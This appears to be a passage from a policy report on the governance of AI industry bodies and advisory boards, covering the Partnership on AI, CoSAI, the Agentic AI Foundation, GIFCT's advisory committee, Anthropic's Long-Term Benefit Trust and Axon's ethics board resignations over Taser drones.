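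Access Now complained that companies didn't change what they did. It did not ask for more seats; non-profits already made up more than half of the partners, and the bylaws gave them half of the board. A board vote could not have made companies change, because the Partnership issues recommendations that they are free to ignore. Lyons's point about time is fair for a young organisation, but it would be a better answer if the Partnership had set out which changes it expected from companies and by when.

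### The Partnership's governance now

In August 2025 the Partnership on AI announced three new directors. Helen King of Google DeepMind joined as Ben Coppin of DeepMind left, and Roslyn Docktor, who leads IBM's technology policy, joined as IBM's Francesca Rossi left. The bylaws no longer reserve seats for the founders, but these two companies kept theirs. Christina Colclough, a workers' advocate who founded The Why Not Lab, joined when a director from the University of Washington's law school left. The board stayed evenly split if the Partnership counts Colclough's organisation on the non-profit side.

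The Partnership on AI's leadership has moved further from the big developers. In 2026 the partnership named Jatin Aythora of the BBC as chair, replacing Jerremy Holland of Apple. The vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft executive, chaired the board when it changed the bylaws, and a Meta executive was a vice-chair until at least 2024.

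The Partnership on AI also has several advisory committees. The largest with a published membership is the SAIGE Council, which launched in October 2025 with 13 experts in fields such as computer science, economics and philosophy. Five months earlier, the Partnership had gathered 22 experts in Chicago and asked them, among other things, what the council's structure and mandate should be. The Frontier Model Forum's founders had promised outsiders a similar chance to comment on the Forum's design.

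Finlay chairs the council, which advises on the Partnership's strategic plan and is meant to help write a public roadmap, according to the Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council* page. Most members work at universities or non-profits, but the first group included employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI member has since left OpenAI. The Partnership announced that Microsoft also made the founding gift to the fund that supports the council. The principle that companies can't earmark their money covers only "primary" corporate funding, but a gift for a named purpose still fits awkwardly with it. Two other groups have narrower subjects. One is a public policy committee, which the Partnership's *PAI announces Policy Steering Committee* introduced as an advisory body. The other covers the European Union and the United Kingdom, and the Partnership named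 its first members in December 2025.

By July 2026 the Partnership had more than 150 partners, but some of the groups that campaign hardest against technology companies no longer appear among them. The ACLU has stayed, but Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which VentureBeat named as members in 2020, are not on the list in the 2025 annual report. The report doesn't explain their absence, and groups leave coalitions for many reasons, including a lack of staff time.

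A new project could answer part of Access Now's complaint. In July 2026 the Partnership announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document their efforts to make AI trustworthy, and a yearly report that will assess the results. Finlay said the field lacks "proof", according to FinanzNachrichten's *Partnership on AI Announces New Global Initiatives to Measure Progress*. The public should get access in spring 2027. The project's value will depend on whether anyone verifies what companies submit, since they are more likely to volunteer their successes.

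### Bodies in which sponsors hold the seats

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) began in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Its public *CoSAI Charter* (2024) defines its purpose as developing and sharing methods that put security first, find and reduce weaknesses in AI systems, and lead to systems that are secure by design. Its six top-level founding sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal, according to OASIS Open (2024). Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI joined at a lower level.

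The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) lets anyone contribute to its technical work, but sponsors get representation on its governing board and technical steering committee, according to its *Mission and Scope* page. The board manages the overall technical agenda, so an independent security researcher can write part of a guide without having a vote on which guides CoSAI produces. This may work well for technical guidance, because a good fix for a security flaw is useful whoever wrote it, but it works less well for deciding which risks deserve attention.

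The Agentic AI Foundation has published a price for its seats. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, created it in December 2025 to keep the development of AI agents open and collaborative. It oversees software such as the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. Its eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

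Platinum membership in the Agentic AI Foundation costs $350,000 and includes a guaranteed seat on the governing board and full voting rights on important governance and policy decisions. The foundation offers eight Platinum memberships and lists the class as currently unavailable. Gold members, the next class down, can nominate candidates for election to a shared seat, while Associate members have no vote.

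Paid membership also brings technical influence at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation reported that its board appointed a technical committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to set the requirements for new projects and review proposals. In February 2026, David Nalley of Amazon Web Services became chair of the board. The foundation has since grown to 190 members, including Consumer Reports, two universities and two US national laboratories, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation expands to 190 member organizations*. This growth makes the foundation more representative but doesn't change who holds the eight guaranteed seats.

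The table compares the three bodies whose rules on seats are clearest.

| | Partnership on AI | Coalition for Secure AI | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal home | Independent charity | Project of OASIS Open | Project of the Linux Foundation |
| Purpose | AI that benefits people and society | AI systems that are secure by design | Open, collaborative development of AI agents |
| Who may join | Companies and non-profits, with board approval | Sponsors; anyone may contribute work | Organisations, in four classes |
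| Company seats on the board | Half, under the bylaws | For sponsors | One for each of eight Platinum members; Gold members share a seat |
| Does money buy a vote? | Not directly | Yes, through sponsorship | Yes, at $350,000 for a guaranteed seat |
| Advisory or expert bodies | SAIGE Council; policy and European committees | Technical steering committee, with sponsor representation | Technical committee of Platinum members |
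| Founding documents | Bylaws on request, with a summary online | Charter online | Fees and voting classes online |

Paying for votes is normal in open-source software, where it does less harm than it might elsewhere. If the Platinum members ran a project badly, other developers could copy the code and continue the project without them. People affected by a weak safety standard have no similar remedy, so a body that used this model to write safety rules would need some other check on its paying members.

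The Linux Foundation has also set up a body closer to safety work, the Appia Foundation, which writes specifications and testing criteria that companies can use to show that their AI systems meet international standards and legal requirements. Its executive director, Craig Shank, says in Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI* that AI systems now make decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools, and that those people deserve to know somebody has assessed the systems properly. The 13 initial members named in Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Launches Appia Foundation To Standardize Assessment Frameworks* include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens, but none represents borrowers, workers or parents. Nemko, another member, sells testing and certification, so it knows more than most about which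 criteria an assessor can test, but it may also end up charging for assessments against criteria it helped to write.

The board of MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, similarly combines expertise with commercial interest. One director listed by MLCommons, James Goel, leads the AI standards group at Qualcomm, which sells chips for running AI. A body's purpose can also favour some firms over others. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, promotes open AI development, which suited Meta's practice at the time of letting people download its models.

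### Counting the votes

Suppose a board has six directors who work for member firms and five who are independent. A simple majority is six votes, so the firms can pass anything if they vote together. If the charter requires two-thirds, they need eight votes and must win over two independents. With seven independents instead of five, a simple majority is seven votes, so the firms need one independent even for ordinary decisions.

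| Board | Threshold | Votes needed | Independents the companies need | Company directors the independents need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 company, 5 independent | Simple majority | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 company, 5 independent | Two-thirds | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 company, 7 independent | Simple majority | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 company, 7 independent | Two-thirds | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The last column shows the drawback of a high threshold. Suppose the five independents want to publish a warning about a member's model. Under a simple majority they have to persuade one company director, but under a two-thirds rule they have to persuade three. A two-thirds rule helps prevent bad decisions, but it also makes it harder to get a reluctant body to act. A charter could set different thresholds for different decisions, such as two-thirds to weaken a safety standard and a simple majority to publish a warning.

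Absences can also let the companies reach a two-thirds majority alone. If the charter counts only the directors present and two of the five independents miss a meeting, nine directors remain and the companies' six votes are enough. Independent members often serve unpaid alongside other jobs (the Partnership's tax return lists one hour a week for its outside directors), so this could easily happen by accident. Counting all directors, present or not, avoids the problem.

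Companies won't always vote as a bloc, because they compete with one another and a safety rating that embarrasses one may please the rest. When they split, a few independent members could decide the vote even on a board with a company majority. The companies are more likely to agree on matters that cost them all money, such as mandatory outside testing, and a body probably needs its independent members most on those votes.

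The Partnership's board has nine company directors and nine non-profit directors. A majority is ten, so neither group can win a vote alone. If Finlay is indeed the nineteenth voting director, her vote would break any tie between the two groups. The board approves her salary, which gives both groups some influence over her.

### Who appoints the directors and who can change the rules

These vote counts assume that independent members can vote against the companies and keep their seats. Suppose the member firms appoint all eleven directors in the example, and the five independents serve three-year terms, with two terms ending in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. In the first year, the firms can replace two independents with more agreeable people and gain the two votes they need to reach two-thirds. They can do this by declining to renew terms, without dismissing anyone.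 An independent who wants a second term may also become more careful about opposing the firms, even if nobody asks.

Power over amendments has a similar effect and can work faster. If a simple majority can change the charter, the six companies don't need the votes of two independents. They can lower the threshold from two-thirds to a simple majority, then pass the measure they wanted by six votes to five. A two-thirds rule therefore protects the independents only if changing the rule also takes at least two-thirds of the vote.

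Existing bodies have different rules for amendments. MEF Forum's board needs only a simple majority for most changes. The Partnership's board changed its own bylaws to let in new companies and more outside voices, which shows that a board can use this power well. As long as the Partnership's seats are split equally between company directors and others, and amendments require a majority of the whole board, company directors would need at least one other vote to undo that balance.

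At least some Linux Foundation funds need the foundation's approval to amend their charters. *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* requires it for any amendment by the fund's governing board, and the *Financial Services Open Source AI Fund* has the same clause. If the Agentic AI Foundation follows this template, its eight Platinum members can't change the rules on their own. But the Linux Foundation also has paying corporate members, so its approval is better protection against a careless amendment than against one that most of the industry wants.

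Advisers can also have a weak position under the bylaws of the parent organisation, the Linux Foundation. Its board can create classes of people called "Advisors" or "Affiliates", who have only the rights the board grants when it creates the class. Directors who can grant these rights by resolution can usually withdraw them the same way. Founders who want an advisory committee to last should put its existence, its access to documents and how it gets its members in the charter itself.

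A fairly simple way to protect independent directors is for the charter to require a separate majority of them, three of the five in this example, for any change to the body's purpose, division of seats, appointment and removal of directors, or voting thresholds. This requirement must also cover the amendment clause, or the companies could delete the protection first. MEF Forum's voting members already have this kind of veto. The independents would also need a say in choosing their successors, or the companies could wait for their terms to end and appoint people who would consent.

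No charter can stop a company from taking a question to a different body. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Partnership, CoSAI, the Agentic AI Foundation, Appia and the Frontier Model Forum, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft has sat on the boards of both the Partnership and the Forum. If a company expects an answer it dislikes from a board with nine outsiders, it can raise the question with a board that has no outsiders. For example, the companies made their information-sharing agreement through the Forum, though secrecy was a good reason to do so.

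## What makes an advisory committee independent?

An advisory committee has no binding vote, so its independence depends on other terms, such as who picks its members and what information they can see. If these terms are loose, a company rarely has to reject advice it dislikes, because it can arrange for the advice to arrive too late or pick advisers who would never give it.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), which came out three months before the Frontier Model Forum launched, describes the main choices in setting up a board that advises or oversees a single AI company. The founders have to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. The paper doesn't recommend a single design because most of the choices depend on context.

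A committee's independence depends heavily on its legal form. An external board is a separate legal entity, so it can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions, although the company's worst legal risk if it ignores them is liability for breach. An internal board consists of employees, who can get information more easily, but management can disband it. A committee that advises an industry body usually has the disadvantages of both. Its members are outsiders who know less, and the body can dissolve the committee because it is not a separate legal entity.

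### What to look for in the terms

How members are appointed probably matters most, because a governing board that picks agreeable advisers will seldom need to overrule them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate formation committee choose the first members, who then choose their successors. This keeps the companies out of the selection, though a committee that picks its own members can also become a group of like-minded friends. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. Without such a rule, the threat of removal may be enough to keep members in line, even if a company never removes anyone.

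Renewable terms can make advisers cautious, as they can independent directors, so it matters who grants the renewal. At Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions at Facebook and Instagram, members can serve up to three terms of three years. A committee of the board recommends renewals, so members have more reason to please their colleagues than to please Meta. A single fixed term removes the problem, but the committee loses experienced members sooner.

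An unpaid committee favours people whose employers or savings can support them, while a paid one may come to depend on the companies it advises. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The source of the money probably matters more than the amount. A company that funds its advisers year by year can cut the budget after an unwelcome report. Schuett and colleagues therefore prefer indirect funding, such as the trust that Meta pays into several years in advance.

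Conflict-of-interest rules need to cover more than an adviser's own finances. A professor may own no shares in an AI company and still run a laboratory that depends on its grants. In a joint body, an adviser could also have ties to one member firm while judging a rival's model. If advisers don't disclose these ties in advance, a company can later use them to discredit advice it doesn't like.

How much a committee can do depends on its access to information, its control of the agenda and its staff. If members see only what the companies choose to show them, their advice may get details wrong, and the board can dismiss it as uninformed. Schuett and colleagues point out that companies can also delay papers or hide the important part in a long document. A committee that doesn't set its own agenda can spend every meeting on plans the board has already approved, and one that meets only when the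 company calls it can't respond to an emergency. Most advisers have other jobs, so they need staff to do the research and write the first draft, and whoever does this has a lot of influence over the result. Axon's board got this help from an outside organisation, the Policing Project.

A company can easily ignore private advice because few people will know that it did. A committee without binding powers has few ways to put pressure on a company, among them publicity and the threat of resignation. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a body that would rely almost entirely on publicity.

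Finally, the board must have a duty to answer the committee's advice in writing. Otherwise, directors can promise to consider the advice and then do nothing, without giving a reason. If they must write a reason down, they first have to agree on it, and the committee can check a year later whether it still holds.

### The counterterrorism forum

The closest working example is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched in 2017. It runs a shared database of hashes (digital fingerprints) of terrorist images and videos, so that one company can find copies of material another has already identified. After a white supremacist murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, the founders turned the forum into an independent organisation.

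GIFCT has a lot in common with the Frontier Model Forum. Four large technology companies founded each of them, both call their governing board the operating board, and both let rivals warn each other of threats. Anthropic also joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Unlike the Forum, however, GIFCT set up its advisory committee.

GIFCT's (2021) interim terms of reference gave seats on its Independent Advisory Committee to seven governments (Kenya's seat was still to be confirmed), the European Commission, a UN counterterrorism office and at least 12 civil society representatives. The governments had to belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to support human rights online, and could not hold a majority of seats. The chair could not represent a company or a government.

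Many human rights groups refused to take part. In February 2020, 18 of them wrote to the four companies that they would not apply for seats (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2020). They objected above all to governments' involvement in the forum. A government would normally need a legal basis to have lawful speech taken down, but inside the forum it could press companies to remove the speech under their own content rules. The groups called this extralegal censorship. They also worried about their own independence, since some non-profits take money from governments that would sit beside them, or could face surveillance and reprisals from those governments. They wrote that civil society's participation would be "window-dressing" unless GIFCT changed course.

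GIFCT's interim director replied privately in April, but the groups found the reply didn't address their concerns. In July, 16 groups wrote to the new executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, a former US official. By then the committee had formed without them and consisted "almost entirely of government officials and academics", in their words. Access Now, which left the Partnership on AI that October, signed both letters. The boycott kept the groups from lending GIFCT their reputations, but it also left the people most likely to object without a seat on the committee. Some of them joined GIFCT's working groups instead.

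GIFCT did act on one of their main demands, an independent assessment of its effects on human rights. It commissioned the assessment from the consultancy BSR and published it in full in July 2021, with a response from Rasmussen. GIFCT had already refined its membership criteria while working with BSR, according to its *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021).

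BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021) discussed concerns about "consultation theater", or consultation for show. It recommended that the committee make formal recommendations, that the operating board respond formally, and that GIFCT publish the exchange along with minutes of both bodies' meetings. It also proposed reviewing in two years whether to give half the board's votes to civil society groups, academics and other experts. The people BSR interviewed disagreed about such votes, both within and between the groups they came from. Supporters expected more accountability, while opponents feared that board seats would lead to capture and preferred a stronger committee.

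Companies hold every vote on GIFCT's board. As of August 2026, its *Governance* page listed Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as board members, along with Discord and Twitch, which the wider membership had elected for the year. The advisory committee's chair attends board meetings without a vote.

### GIFCT's committee against the checklist

The current terms of reference, which GIFCT (2026) posted in January, are much fuller than the interim ones. The table compares them with the checklist.

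| | What the 2026 terms provide | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Committee recommends members and elects its chair; operating board endorses both | Endorsement could become a veto |
| Removal | Two-thirds of the committee can expel a member for misconduct | Misconduct includes harming GIFCT's reputation |
| Term | Three years at most, with staggered rotation; two for the chair | Some members may stay slightly longer |
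| Pay | GIFCT pays the chair; other members can claim expenses, except governments | Operating board approves the budget for expenses |
| Conflicts | Signed policy; members presumptively seek no GIFCT funding; recusal | A member firm may hire an adviser for a specialised project |
| Information | Summarised board minutes; relevant papers before meetings | Staff judge what is relevant |
| Agenda | Chair sets it; committee meets before each quarterly board meeting | Some work depends on requests from GIFCT |
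| Staff | Secretariat that the chair and GIFCT manage together | GIFCT employs it, and manages it alone if there is no chair |
| Publication | Annual report to the board, which may include dissenting views | No stated right to publish |
| Written reply | Board must respond formally to all recommendations | No deadline and no duty to publish |

The committee's terms of office and its agenda both support its independence. The terms include no provision for renewal, so members have little to gain by pleasing the board. Feedback is due at least two weeks before the board meets, which prevents the simplest way of weakening advice, which is to ask for it after the decision.

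Who appoints the committee's members is less clear than the table suggests. The terms treat the board's endorsement almost as a formality, saying the board should communicate it "in a timely manner". But according to the governance page, the operating board "periodically reviews and updates" the committee's composition. It would help to know which document takes precedence if they conflict.

GIFCT's removal clause looks alarming because it covers conduct that would "negatively affect the reputation and goodwill" of the organisation, and honest public criticism can do that. Expulsion requires a two-thirds vote, which offers some protection. In March 2025 the committee had ten civil society members, eight governments and two international organisations, so expelling a member would have taken 14 votes. The governments and international organisations together would have needed four votes from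 civil society. The chair has less protection. If the chair fails to follow the terms of reference, the board asks the vice-chair to take over temporarily, and the terms don't specify who decides that the chair has failed.

The rules on speaking are also restrictive. The committee advises the board in a "single voice", through the chair or the secretariat, and members who write to GIFCT's director about the committee's advice must copy in both. This prevents confusion and stops a company from picking out the one adviser who agrees with it, but it also makes it harder for a worried member to go around a cautious chair. The terms don't forbid members from stating their own views publicly, though the reputation clause might make them hesitate.

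GIFCT has also softened some of the committee's duties. Under the interim terms, the committee was to "evaluate" the membership criteria and its members were to "assess" the organisation's performance. The 2026 terms replace both verbs with "advise". GIFCT's *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025), an advertisement for new committee members, listed the task of evaluating whether member companies keep their commitments, but the terms posted three months later don't mention it. The advertisement may have reused old text, since it still listed Twitter on the operating board. Even so, this is the task that member companies would have most reason to dislike. The committee still assesses GIFCT's progress in its annual report.

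### What the committee has achieved

The clearest gain since 2021 is the duty to reply to the committee, which the interim terms did not include. By March 2025, GIFCT and its board could ignore advice if they gave the committee their reasons, according to the chair in the GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee's *Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025). An earlier committee report recorded a formal response and noted that GIFCT had carried out several recommendations. GIFCT's governance page links to the committee's reports for 2023 and 2024 and to one response from the operating board, although BSR had recommended publishing every exchange.

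The committee made 31 recommendations for 2024 and reported progress on "many" of them, without saying how many. GIFCT had added seven members, for a total of 32, but many were subsidiaries of other companies, and the new ones didn't have much terrorist material on their platforms. The operating board had shrunk to three companies after X, formerly Twitter, left, but it had rewritten its bylaws to allow five to seven, including at least one small platform. It reached five when Discord and Twitch were elected in late 2025, although Amazon owns Twitch. The committee had pushed for a stronger board, so its advice may well have helped, but the companies also had their own reasons to share the work and the cost.

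For 2025 the committee cut its list to three priorities and aligned them with GIFCT's strategic plan. It promised to give quarterly briefings on terrorist threats, suggest companies to recruit, and take questions directly from member firms. The operating board would say how useful the briefings were. Three priorities are easier to follow up than 31 recommendations, and companies may listen more to people who help them. But the committee could end up supplying expertise to companies that judge its work, with less time left to criticise them.

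The membership of GIFCT's advisory committee has also changed. An earlier version of GIFCT's *Who We Are* page listed the US National Security Council, Britain's Home Office and Japan's foreign ministry. None of them is on the August 2026 list, which has six governments (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand), two intergovernmental bodies and ten civil society members. The page gives no reason for the change. The committee's terms require at least 60% of members to come from outside government, and ten out of 18 is about 56%. If the chair and vice-chair are additional members and neither represents a government, the committee reaches exactly 60%.

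Nine of the ten civil society members sit as individuals, and the tenth represents a research school in Singapore. None of the organisations that signed the 2020 letters has a seat in its own name. The share of government seats has fallen since March 2025, but the groups that objected to government seats have not taken up the other seats.

### Appointing directors instead of advising them

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove company directors, a power that GIFCT's committee lacks. It holds this power through a special class of stock. Schuett and colleagues had briefly mentioned such a power in their list of ideas for further research. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. At first it could choose one of five directors, a number due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic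 Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA. Its advice presumably has more influence than a committee's, because the trustees chose most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the trust's powers in Anthropic's prospectus, which don't include dismissing the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust could replace directors until a majority was willing to dismiss him, but that drastic step would be of little use in an ordinary disagreement, such as one over a model's release date.

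Anthropic's seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a separate company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These matters include the election of the directors the trust doesn't elect. The trust was designed for independence, but because it elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent nominating and governance committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

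On the checklist, the trust does well on conflicts of interest and fairly well on appointment. Anthropic says existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". That consultation could be a formality or close to a veto, depending on how the trustees handle it.

An industry body could copy part of this design. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, could let an independent committee choose three directors to join the six from its member firms. The firms could still outvote them six to three, but the three would take part in every decision. If the charter also gave directors the same right to inspect records that MEF Forum's directors have, they could read whatever the body held, which no adviser at GIFCT can do. However, their loyalties would be divided, because directors owe duties to the organisation. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* raised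 the same issue about the trust's appointees, who have responsibilities to shareholders but will remember who nominated them and why.

### Knowledge, ties and secrets

Strict rules against ties make it harder to find people who know the subject. GIFCT's committee chair, Jonathan Russell, used to work on terrorism prevention in Meta's safety policy team, according to GIFCT (2025). He now works for a non-profit, Violence Prevention Network. Meta chairs GIFCT's operating board in 2026. Russell's time at Meta probably helps him recognise when a company is exaggerating the difficulty of a request, but a strict rule would forbid that connection. GIFCT's conflict rules deal mostly with current interests and don't mention past employers.

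Former employees are a bigger problem in AI because they may still hold shares. Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion in its stock market listing, so even a small holding could be worth a great deal. A rule for an AI committee should therefore cover shares and options as well as salaries, and require members to sell or publicly disclose their holdings before taking their seats.

A ban on financial ties can lead to members from outside AI research, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust shows. Its trustees include a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert, a physicist and a leader in global health, and none of the four became known for AI research. This may be fine for choosing directors, which takes judgement about people, but it would be a weakness on a committee that had to decide whether a company had tested a model properly.

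A committee could divide the work between a few technical members with declared industry ties, who explain the evidence but don't vote on recommendations about their former employers, and a majority without ties. It could also hire outside experts to check particular claims. Schuett and colleagues recommend comparing several sources of information, since company reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative.

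Secrecy is the harder part of the problem. An adviser has to know about a dangerous flaw in a model to judge whether companies respond to it properly, and no company will tell her about it unless she promises to keep it confidential. If the companies then ignore her advice, she can't tell anyone what she saw. Her name stays on the website, and readers may assume she is satisfied. An adviser who refuses confidential information can speak freely but may know too little to say much.

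The groups that wrote to GIFCT in 2020 insisted that being transparent with the committee alone was not enough, because the companies' decisions affected people all over the world. They asked for an outside audit of the content that the hashes in the database represented, since people who see only the hashes can't tell whether the companies are removing evidence of war crimes or legitimate reporting.

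A charter can reduce the problem by settling in advance what advisers may publish. They could report each year how many serious concerns they had raised and how many the board had acted on, without describing any of them. Confidentiality about a flaw could also expire once the company had fixed it. BSR suggested publishing the exchanges between GIFCT's committee and its board, with redactions where disclosure would endanger people or their rights. A company that decides on the redactions alone can also remove passages that are merely embarrassing. The charter could instead let the committee's chair decide after hearing the company's objections, and allow an appeal to an outside expert both sides had agreed on before any dispute.

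## What happened when advisers and companies disagreed?

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board from 2018 to 2022. The company followed the board's advice on face recognition in 2019, but most of the members resigned in 2022 over drones armed with Tasers.

### Axon and face recognition

Axon created its AI ethics board to advise it on AI products for the police, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members, and existing members approved later ones. The company also gave the board written promises, called operating principles. One was to discuss with the board, before launch, any product that raised ethical concerns. Members signed agreements to keep products in development secret until Axon made them public.

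About 40 civil rights groups wrote to Axon's new board in April 2018. They wanted Axon to permanently rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras because they thought no safeguard could make it acceptable. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon had invited to join the board declined, some partly because of the secrecy agreements.

In June 2019, the board advised Axon not to develop face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. The technology made too many mistakes on footage from body cameras, and it did worse on people of colour, women and young people. The board left open whether police cameras should ever have it and expected to return to the question as the technology improved. Axon agreed to leave it out, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*.

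This advice was fairly easy to follow. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, so it didn't have to cancel anything. A body camera's battery could not have powered face scanning for a whole shift anyway. Axon may have given up some future sales, since police forces wanted the technology, as Axon's chief executive recalls in Smith (2025), *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*.

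A less famous case from 2020 is a better test because the feature already existed. Axon Citizen, a service that lets the public send evidence to the police, had a tool for submitting material from social media. Axon disconnected the tool after board members raised concerns about privacy, faked videos and over-policing, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

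### The Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to build a Taser that police could mount on a drone or a robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The board members who later resigned wrote it with staff of the Policing Project, so it is one side's account, although it also sets out the arguments of the members who supported the plan.

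The board spent more than a year on the idea and began with the use it found most persuasive. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser close enough without putting an officer in danger. The board designed a small trial for this situation, with strict safeguards. A supervisor would have to approve each use before the Taser could fire, local lawmakers would have to authorise the programme, and every use would lead to a public report. The members then voted on whether Axon should run the trial if it adopted all the safeguards.

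The advisers voted eight to four against trying the drones in a few cities. The minority pointed out that US police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the trial was worth the risk. The majority accepted that the drones might save lives but doubted that police would keep to the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and an officer fired for misconduct can often find work at another agency.

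Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasons to the company, Axon announced it had formally begun developing Taser drones. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon presented the drones as a way to stop mass shootings in under 60 seconds. The board had never evaluated their use in schools. Its chair, Barry Friedman, had begged chief executive Rick Smith not to go public without consulting the members, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

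Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6, 2022, four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time Axon had also bypassed its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had supported it, and the dispute was therefore about more than whether to put Tasers on drones.

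The operating principles entitled the board to discuss risky technology while Axon was still considering it, but the board never had that chance with drones in schools. Axon could still have argued that it had kept its promise about product launches, since it had announced only the start of development.

Smith quickly announced that Axon was "pausing work on this project", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The board disbanded soon afterwards. In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The Markup found a year later that an Axon executive vice president led the council. By then the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website. Axon had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, and was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term possibility, but it said it still had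 no Taser drone for sale.

The new council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, which also offers the council's year-end report for 2023. Smith still speaks well of outside advice, and told police leaders that the council's recommendations were not always easy to hear but that Axon would "rather talk to them early", according to Police1's *Axon CEO Rick Smith urges police leaders to help shape the future* (2026).

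### A condition with nobody to judge it

Axon has also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 it began a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). The body cameras compare faces with two watch lists totalling 7,065 names, according to an Associated Press report reprinted by Ada Derana as *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). About 50 officers wear the cameras. They don't learn of matches during their shifts, and staff analyse the results later at the station.

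The trial doesn't clearly contradict the board's 2019 advice, which applied only until the technology improved. Smith says the technology has become much more accurate. But the board had also wanted nearly equal performance across races, and Axon acknowledges that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman told the Associated Press that a trial was a good idea in principle, but that this one lacked transparency and Axon should disclose its evaluations.

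The old board had planned to judge when the technology was ready. Once that board was gone, Axon could make that judgement alone. Advisers who say "not yet" should therefore try to settle who will later decide whether the technology is ready, and what evidence the decision will require.

### What a resignation can do

Axon announced the drones despite its ethics board's vote against them, but paused the project immediately after nine board members resigned. The nine were well known, and their joint resignation made national news and made it hard for Axon to keep claiming that it listened to its ethics board. A single resignation usually has much less effect. The Partnership on AI, for example, carried on after Access Now left in 2020.

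Resigning also has disadvantages for the advisers. The Axon members gave up what they called an "unparalleled view" of products that police suppliers were planning, and Axon designed the council that replaced them. Advisers can threaten to resign more than once, but a company that has seen them stay after it rejected their advice several times may not believe the threat.

Secrecy agreements also limited what the former members could disclose. They could publish a report on the drones only because Axon had already made the project public. If Axon had gone ahead quietly, they could have resigned but couldn't have told anyone what the product was. A charter could deal with this by letting departing advisers state the general subject of their disagreement, and whether the company had consulted them, without revealing technical details.

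### Google and DeepMind

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. Walker (2019) announced it on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, as an addition to Google's internal process for applying its AI principles. According to Time, Google wanted the council's eight members to advise on difficult questions about products, such as face recognition and biased algorithms. Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) noted that the council's recommendations were also meant to benefit other companies and researchers.

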